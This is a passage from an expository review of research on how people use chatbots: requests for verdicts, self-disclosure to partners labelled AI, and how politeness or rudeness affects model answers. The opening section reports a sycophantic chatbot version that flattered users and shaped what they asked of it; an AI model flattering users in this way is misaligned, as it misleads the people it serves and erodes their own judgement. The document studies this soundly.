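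Cheng and colleagues later ran their judge on the logs, which held 95,405 messages from 1,015 people. Oracle messages made up 5.4 per cent of what people sent to the sycophantic version, 5.5 per cent of what they sent to the challenging version and 4.4 per cent of what they sent to the balanced one. The balanced version differs from the other two by only about one message in a hundred, but people did not choose their version, so this is good evidence that a model's replies affect what users ask of it.

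Flattery alone cannot be the cause, because the version that contradicted people had the same effect. Both versions took positions. When Cheng and colleagues assessed the replies, they found that both versions supplied interpretations and decisions more often than the balanced version did. Users may be more likely to ask a chatbot for another verdict after it has just judged their conduct.

This can happen without any change in what people believe about the AI. After "You were right to be angry", "So should I tell him?" is an easy next message, whatever the user thinks of the program. Ibrahim and colleagues did measure something closer to belief, by asking people each week how inclined they were to take personal questions to the chatbot and to friends and family. People generally preferred friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those who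 had the sycophantic version than among those who had the balanced one. This is evidence for the return link, although no analysis has tested whether the people whose inclinations shifted were the ones who sent more oracle messages.

The effect showed little sign of growing over the three weeks. Oracle messages became more common across sessions in the sycophantic group, and the rises in the other two groups were not statistically significant. But Cheng and colleagues found no difference when they compared the three trends directly.

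### What people remember asking

Users may not know how often they send oracle messages. Cheng and colleagues asked 52 people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters to rank the ways they used AI, choosing from plain descriptions such as "Decide what I should do" and "Help me think through possible options or next steps". The participants then uploaded their chat histories to a tool that labelled the messages and returned only the labels and totals. The histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026.

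Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent use. When an oracle role was among someone's three most common uses, that person had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the alternative roles. As a group, participants ranked asking for decisions third, but it was first. After seeing the results, 35 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Of the 52, 51 accepted the results as accurate.

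Poor memory may be only part of the explanation. The judge labelled only what people typed, but people remember the answer as well. Someone who wrote "Should I take the job?" and received a list of considerations could honestly recall that the AI had helped them think. People may also flatter themselves, since thinking through one's options sounds better than being told what to do. Either way, a survey that asks people how they use AI will probably undercount oracle messages.

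The histories also suggest that the habit is growing. Among each person's subjective personal messages, the odds that a message was an oracle message rose by about 40 per cent a year. Oracle messages stayed flat as a share of all messages, partly because people asked for fewer ghost-written texts. The models also changed a great deal over those years, so it is unclear whether people were forming new habits or responding to new software.

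Twenty-five participants said they used AI about the right amount, and 23 said they used it more than they would like. Nineteen said they intended to send fewer oracle messages, but the study did not track whether they did.

### Models that answer less like oracles

A model can avoid acting as an oracle even when a user treats it as one. If someone asks "Should I do a PhD?", it can recommend for or against, or it can describe what doctoral programmes involve and ask what draws the person to one. Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of getting models to give the second kind of response more often.

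One approach was to add a sentence to the user's message saying what the user wanted. Models gave fewer verdicts when the sentence said the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves, and more when it said the user wanted a quick answer. The researchers also had models choose the user's likely goal before replying. Three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the quick answer 47 to 58 per cent of the time, while four small open models did so at most 8 per cent of the time. A model's assumptions about the user can thus change its reply, much as users' assumptions about a model can change what they ask.

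The other method was to train the four open models further. The researchers took about 6,800 messages that had received oracle-like replies, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less oracle-like reply to each, and trained the models to prefer the new replies. This reduced verdicts about as much as the added sentence did. It also lowered the replies' scores from a program that estimates how much people will like an answer, and scores fell most for the models that changed most.

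People's own choices were more evenly split. In a test with 198 participants, those who picked the reply they preferred chose the retrained model's 46 per cent of the time. Those asked to imagine that they wanted to develop their own interpretation chose it 53 per cent of the time, which is more than the first group but not reliably more than half. The participants compared finished replies to other people's messages, and none held a conversation with a retrained model. The balanced version of GPT-4o received a lower rate of oracle messages, which gives some reason to expect that users of a retrained model would ask it for fewer verdicts. But they might also rephrase the question until they got one, or take it to a different chatbot.

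## What people disclose when told their partner is an AI

People who ask a chatbot for a decision usually have to explain their situation, and may reveal a lot about themselves. *Self-disclosure* means telling a partner personal facts, feelings or experiences. A model can take these into account only if the user mentions them.

Believing that a partner is an AI could make people more guarded or more open. Some may see no point in confiding in a program, while others may tell it things they would be ashamed to tell a person. Researchers have found some evidence for both effects, but they have not always measured what people actually disclosed.

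### A conversation with replies written in advance

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) report a label experiment in which the label could not affect the partner's replies. They used the Fast Friends Procedure, which is designed to make strangers feel close quickly by having them answer the same series of increasingly personal questions. Students at German universities typed answers online to eight questions on subjects such as their most treasured memory and what they valued most in a friendship. After each answer, they read their partner's answer to the same question.

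No participant had a live partner. Six students had answered the questions earlier in a laboratory, and PaLM 2, a Google language model, had answered them as six invented students. Each participant read one of these twelve sets of answers, with random pauses to make the exchange seem live. As in Shechtman and Horowitz's scripted experiment, the replies did not depend on what participants typed, but these participants discussed their own lives rather than survival in a desert.

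Kleinert and colleagues varied the label independently of who had written the answers, so some people who thought they were talking to an AI were reading a human's words. There were 334 participants:

| Average | Partner labelled human | Partner labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the partner, from 1 to 9 | 4.17 | 3.72 |
| Words written | 198 | 182 |
| Words about oneself, emotions or social life, as a share of all words | 34.05% | 34.14% |

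People who thought their partner was human felt closer to it and wrote about 9 per cent more than people who thought it was an AI. The share of personal words was almost identical in both groups, so by this measure the AI label did not make answers less personal. The total number of personal words still fell slightly because the answers were shorter.

Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people were less motivated to engage with an AI, so they wrote less and felt less close to it. Participants who wrote more did feel closer, but this correlation does not show that writing more caused the closeness. Some people may also be reluctant to report closeness to a program, however much they wrote to it.

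### What the word count misses

A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count calculates the share of personal words. It counts words on its lists of pronouns such as "I" and "my", emotion words such as "happy" and "cry", and social words such as "friend" and "talk", then divides that count by the total number of words.

This is a crude measure of disclosure. "I love my friends and my family" would score very high although it reveals almost nothing, while "The scan found a tumour" would score close to zero. The questions also determined much of the wording, since almost anyone describing a treasured memory will write "I" and mention other people. Participants may therefore have told the supposed AI less intimate things without using a smaller share of these words. Readers who did not know the labels could check this by rating how intimate each answer was.

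Message length has the opposite weakness, since people can write a lot without revealing anything. Other researchers ask participants how much they disclosed, or count the pieces of personal information in their messages. These measures can give different results for the same conversations.

### Partners who reveal more about themselves

Kleinert and colleagues also examined how the partner's own disclosures affected people. In a second, overlapping experiment, all 322 participants believed their partner was human, but some read the students' answers and others read PaLM 2's. Some participants answered the personal questions, and others answered small-talk questions.

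After the personal questions, people felt closer to PaLM 2's invented students (4.48) than to the real ones (3.85). After small talk, there was no reliable difference. PaLM 2's answers to the personal questions also contained more personal words (38.0 per cent) than the real students' answers did (32.3 per cent). Participants seem to have responded with more personal words of their own, which made up 34.8 per cent of what they wrote to PaLM 2's characters and 33.3 per cent of what they wrote to the real students.

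That difference only just reached statistical significance, and the two sets of answers may have differed in other ways that mattered. But the difference is much larger than the 0.1-point difference between the two labels. At least on this measure, what the partner wrote seems to have mattered more than what people thought the partner was.

Everyone in this comparison believed their partner was human, so it cannot show whether people also open up to a partner they know is a program. Other research suggests that they sometimes do. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. Users interviewed for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) also felt invited to share more when their AI partners did. However, *Uncanny Valley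 in Conversation?* (2026) calls the findings on machine self-disclosure mixed and mentions a chatbot whose deep disclosures did not create intimacy.

### The virtual interviewer

An older experiment, *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014), is the usual evidence that people open up more to machines. Participants talked aloud with an animated interviewer on a screen. The interviewer asked about their background and then about possible symptoms, for example how easily they got a good night's sleep.

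The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer. They told others that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose her responses. Independently of what participants were told, either software or a human operator actually controlled her, using the same library of questions and responses. The operators were not supposed to know what participants had been told, and the researchers excluded sessions in which an operator found out.

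People who believed a computer controlled the interviewer reported less fear that she would judge them than people who believed a human did (average total scores of 16.54 and 18.61). They also scored lower on a questionnaire that measures how far people try to present themselves favourably (56.29 compared with 59.76). Whether a human or software actually controlled her made no reliable difference to either score, so the differences came from what people believed rather than how the interviewer behaved.

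However, the belief that mattered may have been about being watched rather than about what a machine is. People in the "human" group believed a stranger was watching them from another room, although software was really in control for many of them. One complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." A person might feel equally uncomfortable with a fully automatic interviewer if researchers would later watch the recording.

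The sample also shrank from 239 people to 154, partly because the researchers removed those whose answer about who controlled the interviewer did not match what they had been told. Removing them may have left the groups less comparable, as with the doubters whom Shechtman and Horowitz removed.

Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of disclosure. Their participants reported feeling less afraid, but this does not show that they revealed more. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) summarises related research in which people who believed they were talking to a machine also showed their emotions more intensely and seemed more willing to disclose. Even so, the virtual interviewer result does not contradict the Fast Friends result, because people can be less afraid of a machine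 and still write less to it.

### More recent tests

Small studies since 2025 mostly agree with Kleinert and colleagues about the length of answers. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) had 22 adults talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as a human research assistant called Sam and the other as Chatbot D12. Both asked about health, work, social life and personal goals. As Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, people gave Sam longer answers and felt they had disclosed more to him. But the results again depended on the measure, since people's answers to D12 expressed stronger emotions.

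Most participants suspected that Sam was also a chatbot. Laban concluded that the introduction itself had affected them, rather than any belief that Sam was human. This fits Nass and Moon's theory that social cues trigger habits. But people who see through a cover story may also guess what the researchers hope to find and go along with it.

*Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) covers three laboratory experiments, with 114 participants in total, in which a real person, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker each asked personal questions. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reports that the themes people talked about did not differ significantly in such comparisons. This may be little evidence of how willing people were to disclose, since the questions largely set the themes.

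Alsaad and colleagues tested a more sensitive subject by asking 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Some imagined seeing a doctor in person, some saw a text chat with a doctor, and others saw the same chat with a medical chatbot. If people feel freer to tell a machine about things that carry a stigma, those who saw the chatbot should have been more willing to disclose them.

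In a study by Alsaad and colleagues, people's average willingness to disclose, on what appears to be a seven-point scale, was 4.78 for a doctor in the room, 4.23 for a doctor by text and 3.85 for a chatbot. People also felt no less inhibited with the chatbot than with either doctor. Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to disclose sensitive health information to chatbots than to humans, but the difference between the chatbot and the doctor by text could be due to chance.

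That comparison was also weak because the doctor's label was not very convincing. Participants rated their agreement that they had chatted with a machine on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.92 for the chatbot and 5.12 for the doctor by text, so many people in both groups seem to have pictured a machine. Participants also had nothing real to hide, because they were only imagining the consultation.

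### The wish to connect and the fear of judgement

The results of the two main experiments may be compatible if believing that a partner is a machine has two effects. It may weaken people's wish to connect, because there is no one to get to know. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, point out that chatbots have no tangible needs, so users cannot gain the benefits of supporting them. It may also weaken the fear of judgement. People have little to fear when sharing a happy memory, so the weaker wish to connect would lead them to tell a machine less. When they have a shameful secret, the reduced fear might matter more, and they would tell it more.

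*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which 1,951 participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. On average, they expected the human to be more supportive but more judgmental. Both expectations helped predict their choice, and expected support had a slightly larger effect than expected judgment.

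About two thirds chose the AI. They expected almost as much support from it as from a human, and much less judgement. Those who chose the human expected equal judgement from both but much more support from the human. Whether people disclose more to an AI or to a human may therefore depend on the person as well as the topic. Someone who expects sympathy from strangers may tell a human more about an experience that another person would disclose only to a machine.

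These results concern whom people prefer to confide in, not how much they then disclose. A direct test of the idea would vary both the label and the sensitivity of the subject, keep the replies the same, and measure what people reveal. Kleinert and colleagues varied the label only with the personal questions, and Alsaad and colleagues used a single sensitive question. For now, the explanation is plausible, but the only one of these experiments to use a clearly stigmatised subject does not support it.

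Shi and colleagues also tested whether getting the preferred partner changed the conversation. In two of the studies, they randomly assigned people to a five-minute chat with an AI or a human listener, regardless of which they had chosen. People who had chosen the AI and got it rated its empathy higher than people who had chosen a human but were assigned the AI. Yet a language model's scores of the AI's replies showed no difference in empathy between the two groups. As in the persuasion experiments, people's expectations seem to have changed how they received the replies more than what the AI wrote.

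The conversations changed people's expectations, which is evidence for the return link. People who talked to the AI found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Those who talked to a human found that person much less judgmental than expected, but no more supportive. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human.

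### Empathy and privacy

A user who thinks a chatbot cannot judge anyone may still hold something back because they worry about who will read the conversation later. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that concerns about trust and privacy explain their results, but they measured neither.

Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the United States who had found a chatbot empathetic. Almost all thought the chatbot was only imitating empathy, and most said it could not share their feelings or care about them. One participant said that with an AI "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" in its empathy because that is more comforting.

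Despite this scepticism, they reported that a chatbot's detailed understanding of their situation and its useful advice led them to disclose more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. People, like Weizenbaum's secretary, can therefore confide in a chatbot without believing that it has feelings.

Some participants raised privacy concerns before the interviewers brought them up. One contrasted chatbots with healthcare professionals, who have a legal duty to protect patients' information, and wondered who might see or analyse what people type. The interviews show that users have such worries, but not how often these stop them from disclosing something, because Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had experienced a chatbot as empathetic and relied on their memories of what they had disclosed.

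### Disclosure over days and weeks

People who use the same chatbot repeatedly may tell it more over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had no information from earlier sessions. A second received summaries of the previous conversations, and a third received a profile based on a questionnaire each person had filled in before the study.

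Participants rated their conversations as deeper and more intimate as the days went on, and these ratings did not differ reliably between the three versions of the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues also used software to count the opinions, experiences, feelings and facts that people shared. This count rose by about 0.25 a day with the version that remembered conversations and 0.16 a day with the version that remembered nothing. People may therefore have shared more with the version that had a memory without noticing, much as the ChatGPT and Claude users in the previous section misjudged what they most often asked for.

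The evidence for this is tentative. The researchers had not planned the count as a main test, and the difference between the two versions' averages over all five days (3.34 and 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance. A higher count also does not mean more intimate disclosures, since an opinion about punctuality counts as much as an account of an affair.

If the difference is real, a feeling of being known probably does not explain it. The version with the questionnaire profile felt at least as personal to participants as the one that remembered conversations, but it did not clearly increase the count. A chatbot that remembers yesterday's quarrel can ask how it ended, and the answer is likely to contain new personal information. In that case, the chatbot's replies would draw out disclosures without first changing what the user believes about it.

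Over the five days, participants also became more accepting of people sharing intimate information with AI. Their views on this shifted more than their views on seeking advice, care or friendship from AI. Because everyone used a chatbot, the study cannot separate the effect of using it from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

Shi and colleagues found a similar change over a longer period, in a 28-day study with OpenAI. Daily conversations with ChatGPT moved the 981 participants' preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Disclosure may therefore partly cause people's beliefs about AI as well as result from them, because someone who found it helpful to confide in a chatbot has a reason to do so again.

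## Politeness towards chatbots and its effect on their answers

People's beliefs about an AI may affect how politely they write to it, as well as what they tell it. Someone who sees a chatbot as a tool has no more reason to say "please" to it than to a search box. Whether this changes the answer depends on how much models respond to tone. Researchers have measured how beliefs affect politeness and how politeness affects answers, almost always in separate studies. People seem to write less politely to chatbots than to humans, but ordinary courtesy makes little difference to whether a chatbot's answers are right.

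### Customers writing to human agents and to chatbots

*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customer messages to human service agents with customer messages to chatbots running on language models. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

| Quality | Score of messages to humans, relative to messages to chatbots |
|---|---|
| Politeness and formality | 14.5% higher |
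| Grammar | 5.3% higher |
| Variety of vocabulary | 1.4% higher |
| Useful information | no reliable difference |
| Clarity | no reliable difference |
| Strength of emotion | no reliable difference |

Customers thus seem to have taken more care over their wording with humans, but they gave the chatbots just as much information.

Zhang and Yu illustrate the two styles with a message about a trip to Paris that asks, "Can you help me find good flight and hotel options?" Claude's terse version is "paris next month. flights hotels?" Its polite version opens with "Good afternoon!", says the writer "would appreciate your help finding the best deals on both flights and accommodations", and ends with thanks. The example exaggerates the difference between real customers, since Claude's polite rewrites scored 67.5 per cent higher on politeness than the messages people had actually sent to human agents.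 Language models are also too polite when they play users in tests. A rewrite meant to change only the tone can easily change the request too. Here, "the best deals" puts more weight on price than "good" options does.

Zhang and Yu attribute the gap to customers' beliefs about chatbots, which people may consider less sensitive or less able to grasp nuance. This is an inference, because the study did not measure these beliefs or randomly assign customers to a human or a chatbot. Customers with simple requests may have been more likely to get the chatbot. Human agents may also have written more warmly, and customers may have responded with similar warmth.

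The scoring adds some uncertainty. Claude judged each message separately, without a label showing who had received it, which guards against one kind of bias. But Zhang and Yu do not report having human readers check the scores. For privacy reasons they also published only relative differences, so the 14.5 per cent difference could be between curt and civil messages, or between civil and very formal ones.

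Other evidence makes it likely that belief explains part of the gap. Zhang and Yu cite a study of a service in which humans and software handled chats together. Customers who knew a human was involved wrote longer messages and more complex sentences, mainly because they wanted to make a good impression. People in Shechtman and Horowitz's scripted experiment also wrote more when they thought they were talking to a human.

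### Whether blunt messages are harder to understand

Companies often train service chatbots on old conversations between customers and human agents. If customers write to chatbots differently, the chatbot may misunderstand them. Zhang and Yu tested this with *intent recognition*, in which a model reads a customer's first message and picks the customer's need from a fixed list. They trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on 13,000 messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots.

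Training on the original messages plus both terse and polite rewrites raised accuracy by 2.9 per cent compared with training on the originals alone. Training only on terse rewrites lowered accuracy by 2.6 per cent, and training only on polite ones lowered it by 1.8 per cent. Zhang and Yu also left the model unchanged and had Claude rewrite blunt messages in the style customers use with humans before the model received them. This lowered accuracy by 1.9 per cent.

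Zhang and Yu conclude that models should be trained on a variety of styles. The gain was small, at most 39 of the 1,357 test messages. The mixed training set also contained three versions of every message, so the model may have improved partly because it had three times as many examples.

The failure of the rewriting is more informative about tone. If bluntness had been the main obstacle, the more polished messages should have been easier to classify. The rewrites may instead have blurred details the model needed, in which case small changes in content did more harm than the customers' bluntness.

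### "Please" and "thank you" from turn to turn

Politeness also changes within a conversation. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) analysed chats from April to August 2023 on a free website where people tried out various language models. They removed conversations that were not in English or seemed automated, which left about 295,000. For each message, they calculated the share of polite words, such as "please" or "thanks".

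Users said "please" much more often in their second message than in their first, after which its use fell and levelled off. They also thanked the model more often in the second message and more often again by the fourth, and thanks typically came in a user's last message. After the first reply, they addressed the model as "you" more often and wrote shorter, simpler messages.

Schneider and colleagues conjecture that users first think of the model as a machine, then begin to treat it more like a person after reading a fluent reply. This would be an example of the return link. They say laboratory studies would have to confirm the conjecture, and their own figures have simpler explanations.

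Politeness was measured as a share of the words in each message. Second messages were shorter, so this share could have risen even if people said "please" no more often. A single "please" makes up 1 per cent of a 100-word message but 5 per cent of a 20-word message. Thanks come later because a user has nothing to thank the model for until it has replied. The later figures also exclude anyone who left after one reply, so the group of users changed from turn to turn. If users had come to see the model as a person, it is unclear why "please" became less common again in the third message.

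### What people say they do and what the logs show

Most people say they are polite to chatbots. Moore (2026), in *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*, reports that some also apologise to them.

The figure from chat logs is lower. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, used GPT-4-Turbo to classify 15,961 opening messages from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It labelled 20.8 per cent of them polite, including those that used only indirect forms such as "could you".

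The two figures can both be right, because the first counts people and the second counts messages. If everyone said "please" in one message out of five, they could all truthfully call themselves polite, but only 20 per cent of messages would be polite. Most thanks also come in later messages, so a count of opening messages misses them. People may still overstate how polite they are. Researchers could check this by comparing people's answers with their chat histories, as Cheng and colleagues did for requests.

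Politeness in the logs also seems to have declined. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 messages from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found fewer polite expressions in the later set. Purely social messages, such as greetings and thanks, fell from 23 to 16, but these numbers are too small to establish a trend. The largest change was a drop of 14.9 percentage points in how often users stated what they wanted ChatGPT to do. More of them wrote something like "Here's the song" and left ChatGPT to work out that they wanted a translation.

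Šekrst and Karlić infer that users have learned to trust ChatGPT to understand incomplete requests. Zhang and Yu explained terse messages in nearly the opposite way, saying that users doubt a chatbot's grasp of nuance, and the messages are consistent with either belief. The two samples also came from different people, at a time when ChatGPT was gaining many new users, so the change does not necessarily mean that anyone's habits shifted.

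### Rude prompts and correct answers

To test the second link, researchers usually write the *prompts* (messages to the model) themselves. They put a polite or rude phrase before a question with a known answer and count how often the model answers correctly.

*Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) tested prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. The most polite English version began "Could you please", and the rudest ended with "you scum bag!" GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two older models, made more errors with the rudest prompts. GPT-4's accuracy varied between 73.9 and 79.1 per cent but did not rise or fall steadily with politeness. It scored 76.5 per cent with the rudest prompts and 75.8 per cent with the most polite.

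A smaller study at Penn State University drew much more attention because it suggested that rudeness helps. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, asked GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions, each in five tones. A very polite prompt might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose with each step towards rudeness, from 80.8 per cent for very polite prompts to 84.8 per cent for very rude ones.

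Those four points amount to two questions out of 50. Dobariya and Kumar found the difference highly statistically significant, but they calculated this from ten runs of the same questions. A model tends to repeat its answers, so their test shows that GPT-4o would probably do much the same if given these 50 questions again, not that rudeness would help with other questions. ChatGPT also wrote the questions and supplied the answer key, and with a gap of two questions, one or two mistakes in the key could matter.

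In February 2026 the same researchers ran the 50 questions on GPT-4o again. Very polite prompts scored 82.2 per cent and very rude ones 82.6 per cent, while neutral prompts did worst at 80.4 per cent. Dobariya and Kumar (2026) describe the pattern as weak and noisy in their second paper, *Mind Your Tone*. The press was still reporting the original finding in November 2026, when Fortune led with it again in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*.

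In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) borrowed phrases from the first Penn State study for a larger test. They put 1,446 questions in six subjects to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They also calculated the uncertainty across questions rather than across runs, which is needed to judge whether a result would hold with new questions.

The models were usually slightly less accurate with very rude prompts than with other tones, but only four of the 54 comparisons between tones within a subject were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The largest differences were in philosophy, where GPT-4o mini and Llama were about three points less accurate with very rude prompts than with neutral ones. When Cai and colleagues grouped the subjects into sciences and humanities, no difference between tones reached two points.

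### How much an ordinary "please" matters

In their second paper, published in May 2026, Dobariya and Kumar also tested four models on 570 questions from a standard benchmark, and added two more tones, extreme flattery and threats. In a July paper, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), they tested the same models on 570 questions from that benchmark. This time they used different phrases for each tone and told the models to reason step by step before answering.

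| Model | Polite minus neutral, May | Polite minus neutral, July | Best minus worst tone, May | Best minus worst tone, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.3 | +0.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | −1.3 | −0.2 | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.5 | −1.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | +2.1 | −0.5 | 12.5 | 3.0 |

All figures are differences in accuracy, in percentage points.

The effect of politeness changed direction in three of the four models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, neutral was the worst of the seven tones in May and the best in July, and tone had a statistically significant effect both times. These tests again relied on repeated runs, so they show that a model responds consistently to particular phrases, but not that it responds consistently to politeness or rudeness.

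The large gaps in May came from extreme prompts. GPT-5-nano scored 82.4 per cent with neutral prompts and 71.2 per cent with threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you". Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did worst when the prompt called it the greatest of human inventions. Both gaps shrank in July, perhaps because a distracting opening affects a model less when it works through the problem, but the phrases changed too, so the comparison cannot prove this. Dobariya and Kumar suggest, speculatively by their own account, that tone might switch a model between different modes of reasoning.

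These differences are too small and unpredictable to matter to someone deciding whether to say "please" before a factual question. The polite phrases changed accuracy by at most 2.1 points in May and 1.1 points in July, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that courtesy sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and that it was hard to predict which. A developer who relies on a small model to answer at once has more reason to care, since 11 or 12 points is a large loss. But few users are likely to open with a death threat or lavish praise, even if some insult chatbots at length.

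Customers' messages to humans and to chatbots also probably differ much less in politeness than "Would you be so kind" and "You poor creature" do. If a user's belief about the AI changes only how polite they are, that belief should therefore have little effect on how accurately a model answers factual questions.

This conclusion is limited to models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5-nano got more than 99 per cent right in every tone on the 50-question test, but this does not prove that better models ignore tone, because scores that high left almost no room for tone to make a difference.

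Most of these tests also used multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about how tone affects advice or writing. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) rated the quality of five models' responses in English, Hindi and Spanish. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11 per cent, and impolite ones lowered it. The effects varied with the model, the language and whether the earlier conversation had been polite. Tone may therefore matter more for open-ended replies, although no general rule has emerged.

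### Tone and the length of replies

Kumar and Dobariya's July study was mainly about cost. Companies that offer language models to businesses usually charge by the *token*, a word or fragment of a word, so longer replies cost more. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote an average of 1,222 tokens after neutral prompts and 2,195 after polite ones. The paper's widely quoted figure of 44.3 per cent is this difference as a share of the longer reply. GPT-4o's replies ranged from 223 tokens after rude prompts to 291 after flattering ones.

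Kumar told Fortune that rude, urgent language draws shorter responses and that polite or flattering language draws longer ones. But the prompts also contained different instructions. The rude one included "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", the neutral one requested "the single letter corresponding to the correct option", and the polite one requested a careful evaluation of the question. The rude prompt may have drawn shorter responses because it told the model to be brief, and a courteous request for brevity might have had the same effect.

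*Should We Respect LLMs?* had a similar problem. Its neutral prompts used "Don't", but its most polite ones used "You don't need to", which permits the action instead of forbidding it.

Telling a chatbot to hurry can affect the accuracy of its answers as well as their length. Kumar and Dobariya examined 25 questions that Flash Lite got right after the neutral prompt and wrong after the rude one. In about 20 of them, it chose a plausible wrong answer, often after taking a shortcut. On a physics question about a launch from a moving truck, the model responded to the rude prompt by applying a standard rule for launch angles and treating the truck's speed as irrelevant, which gave a wrong answer in 435 tokens. After the neutral prompt, it worked through the full calculation in 10,358 tokens and got the answer right. On average, however, Flash Lite's replies to rude prompts were 35 per cent longer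 than its replies to neutral ones.

Alavi and colleagues came closer to isolating politeness. They had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite each of the 15,961 real opening messages, making polite ones plain and plain ones polite while changing as little else as possible. They then sent both versions to GPT-4-Turbo. Sending recorded messages to a model again to see how its reply changes is called *replay*.

The polite versions got slightly shorter replies, the opposite of what Kumar described. After adjusting for message length, the difference was 14 tokens out of nearly 500, or about 3 per cent. With so many messages, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but no user would notice it. Alavi and colleagues estimate that it could be worth up to $11 million a month to OpenAI if all requests to its paid service were polite, compared with none.

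The two studies conflict partly because they compared different things. The plain messages in Alavi and colleagues' study were direct, such as "Find me a stevia-free chocolate protein powder", but did not insult the model or ask it to be brief. The study also covered only first messages, so it left out the separate "thank you" at the end of a conversation, which makes the model write another reply and may well cost more than a "please" saves. Šekrst and Karlić recount that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has put the cost of users' courtesies at tens of millions of dollars a year and called it "money well spent".

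### Praise, blame and anger

Real users react to what the model has written, rather than putting a fixed phrase in front of a question. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) had people write their own emotional messages to GPT-4o. Participants first asked it for a public statement from a toy company whose product had led to health complaints, then asked it twice to improve the statement. The researchers randomly assigned them to praise GPT-4o, blame it, express anger or stay neutral.

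The analysis covered 131 people. Four raters judged how much the statement improved, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Tone of the user's messages | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Praise | 3.70 |
| Anger | 3.53 |
| Blame | 3.32 |
| Neutral | 2.84 |

Praise led to about two thirds of a standard deviation more improvement than a neutral tone, and anger led to about half a standard deviation more. The difference between blame and a neutral tone could be due to chance. The effects of praise and anger are much larger than the effects in the multiple-choice tests, and if they are real, anyone who uses a chatbot for writing could notice them.

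Warmth cannot be the whole explanation, since anger worked almost as well as praise. People who express a feeling may also explain it. An angry user might complain that the statement never apologises to parents, which tells GPT-4o what to fix, while a neutral user might only ask for a better version. Bernays and colleagues accounted for the length of the messages but not for what they asked for. They could test whether the requests explain the effect by replaying the same messages with the emotional words removed.

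The ratings may also not have been fully impartial. The raters did not know the study's hypotheses or which tone each participant had been assigned, but the research assistants also checked whether participants had expressed the right emotion, and anyone who read an angry message could guess the assigned tone. The comparisons between tones also appear to treat each person's two revised statements as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

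Participants also asked GPT-4o whether the company should warn its customers if doing so might destroy the business and eliminate 200 jobs. The evidence that tone affected this advice is weak. The overall differences between the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance, and the paper's descriptions of them conflict. According to the abstract, anger made GPT-4o give less weight to the company's interests and blame made it give more weight to the public's, but according to the results section, anger reduced the weight on the public's interests and blame reduced the weight on the company's.

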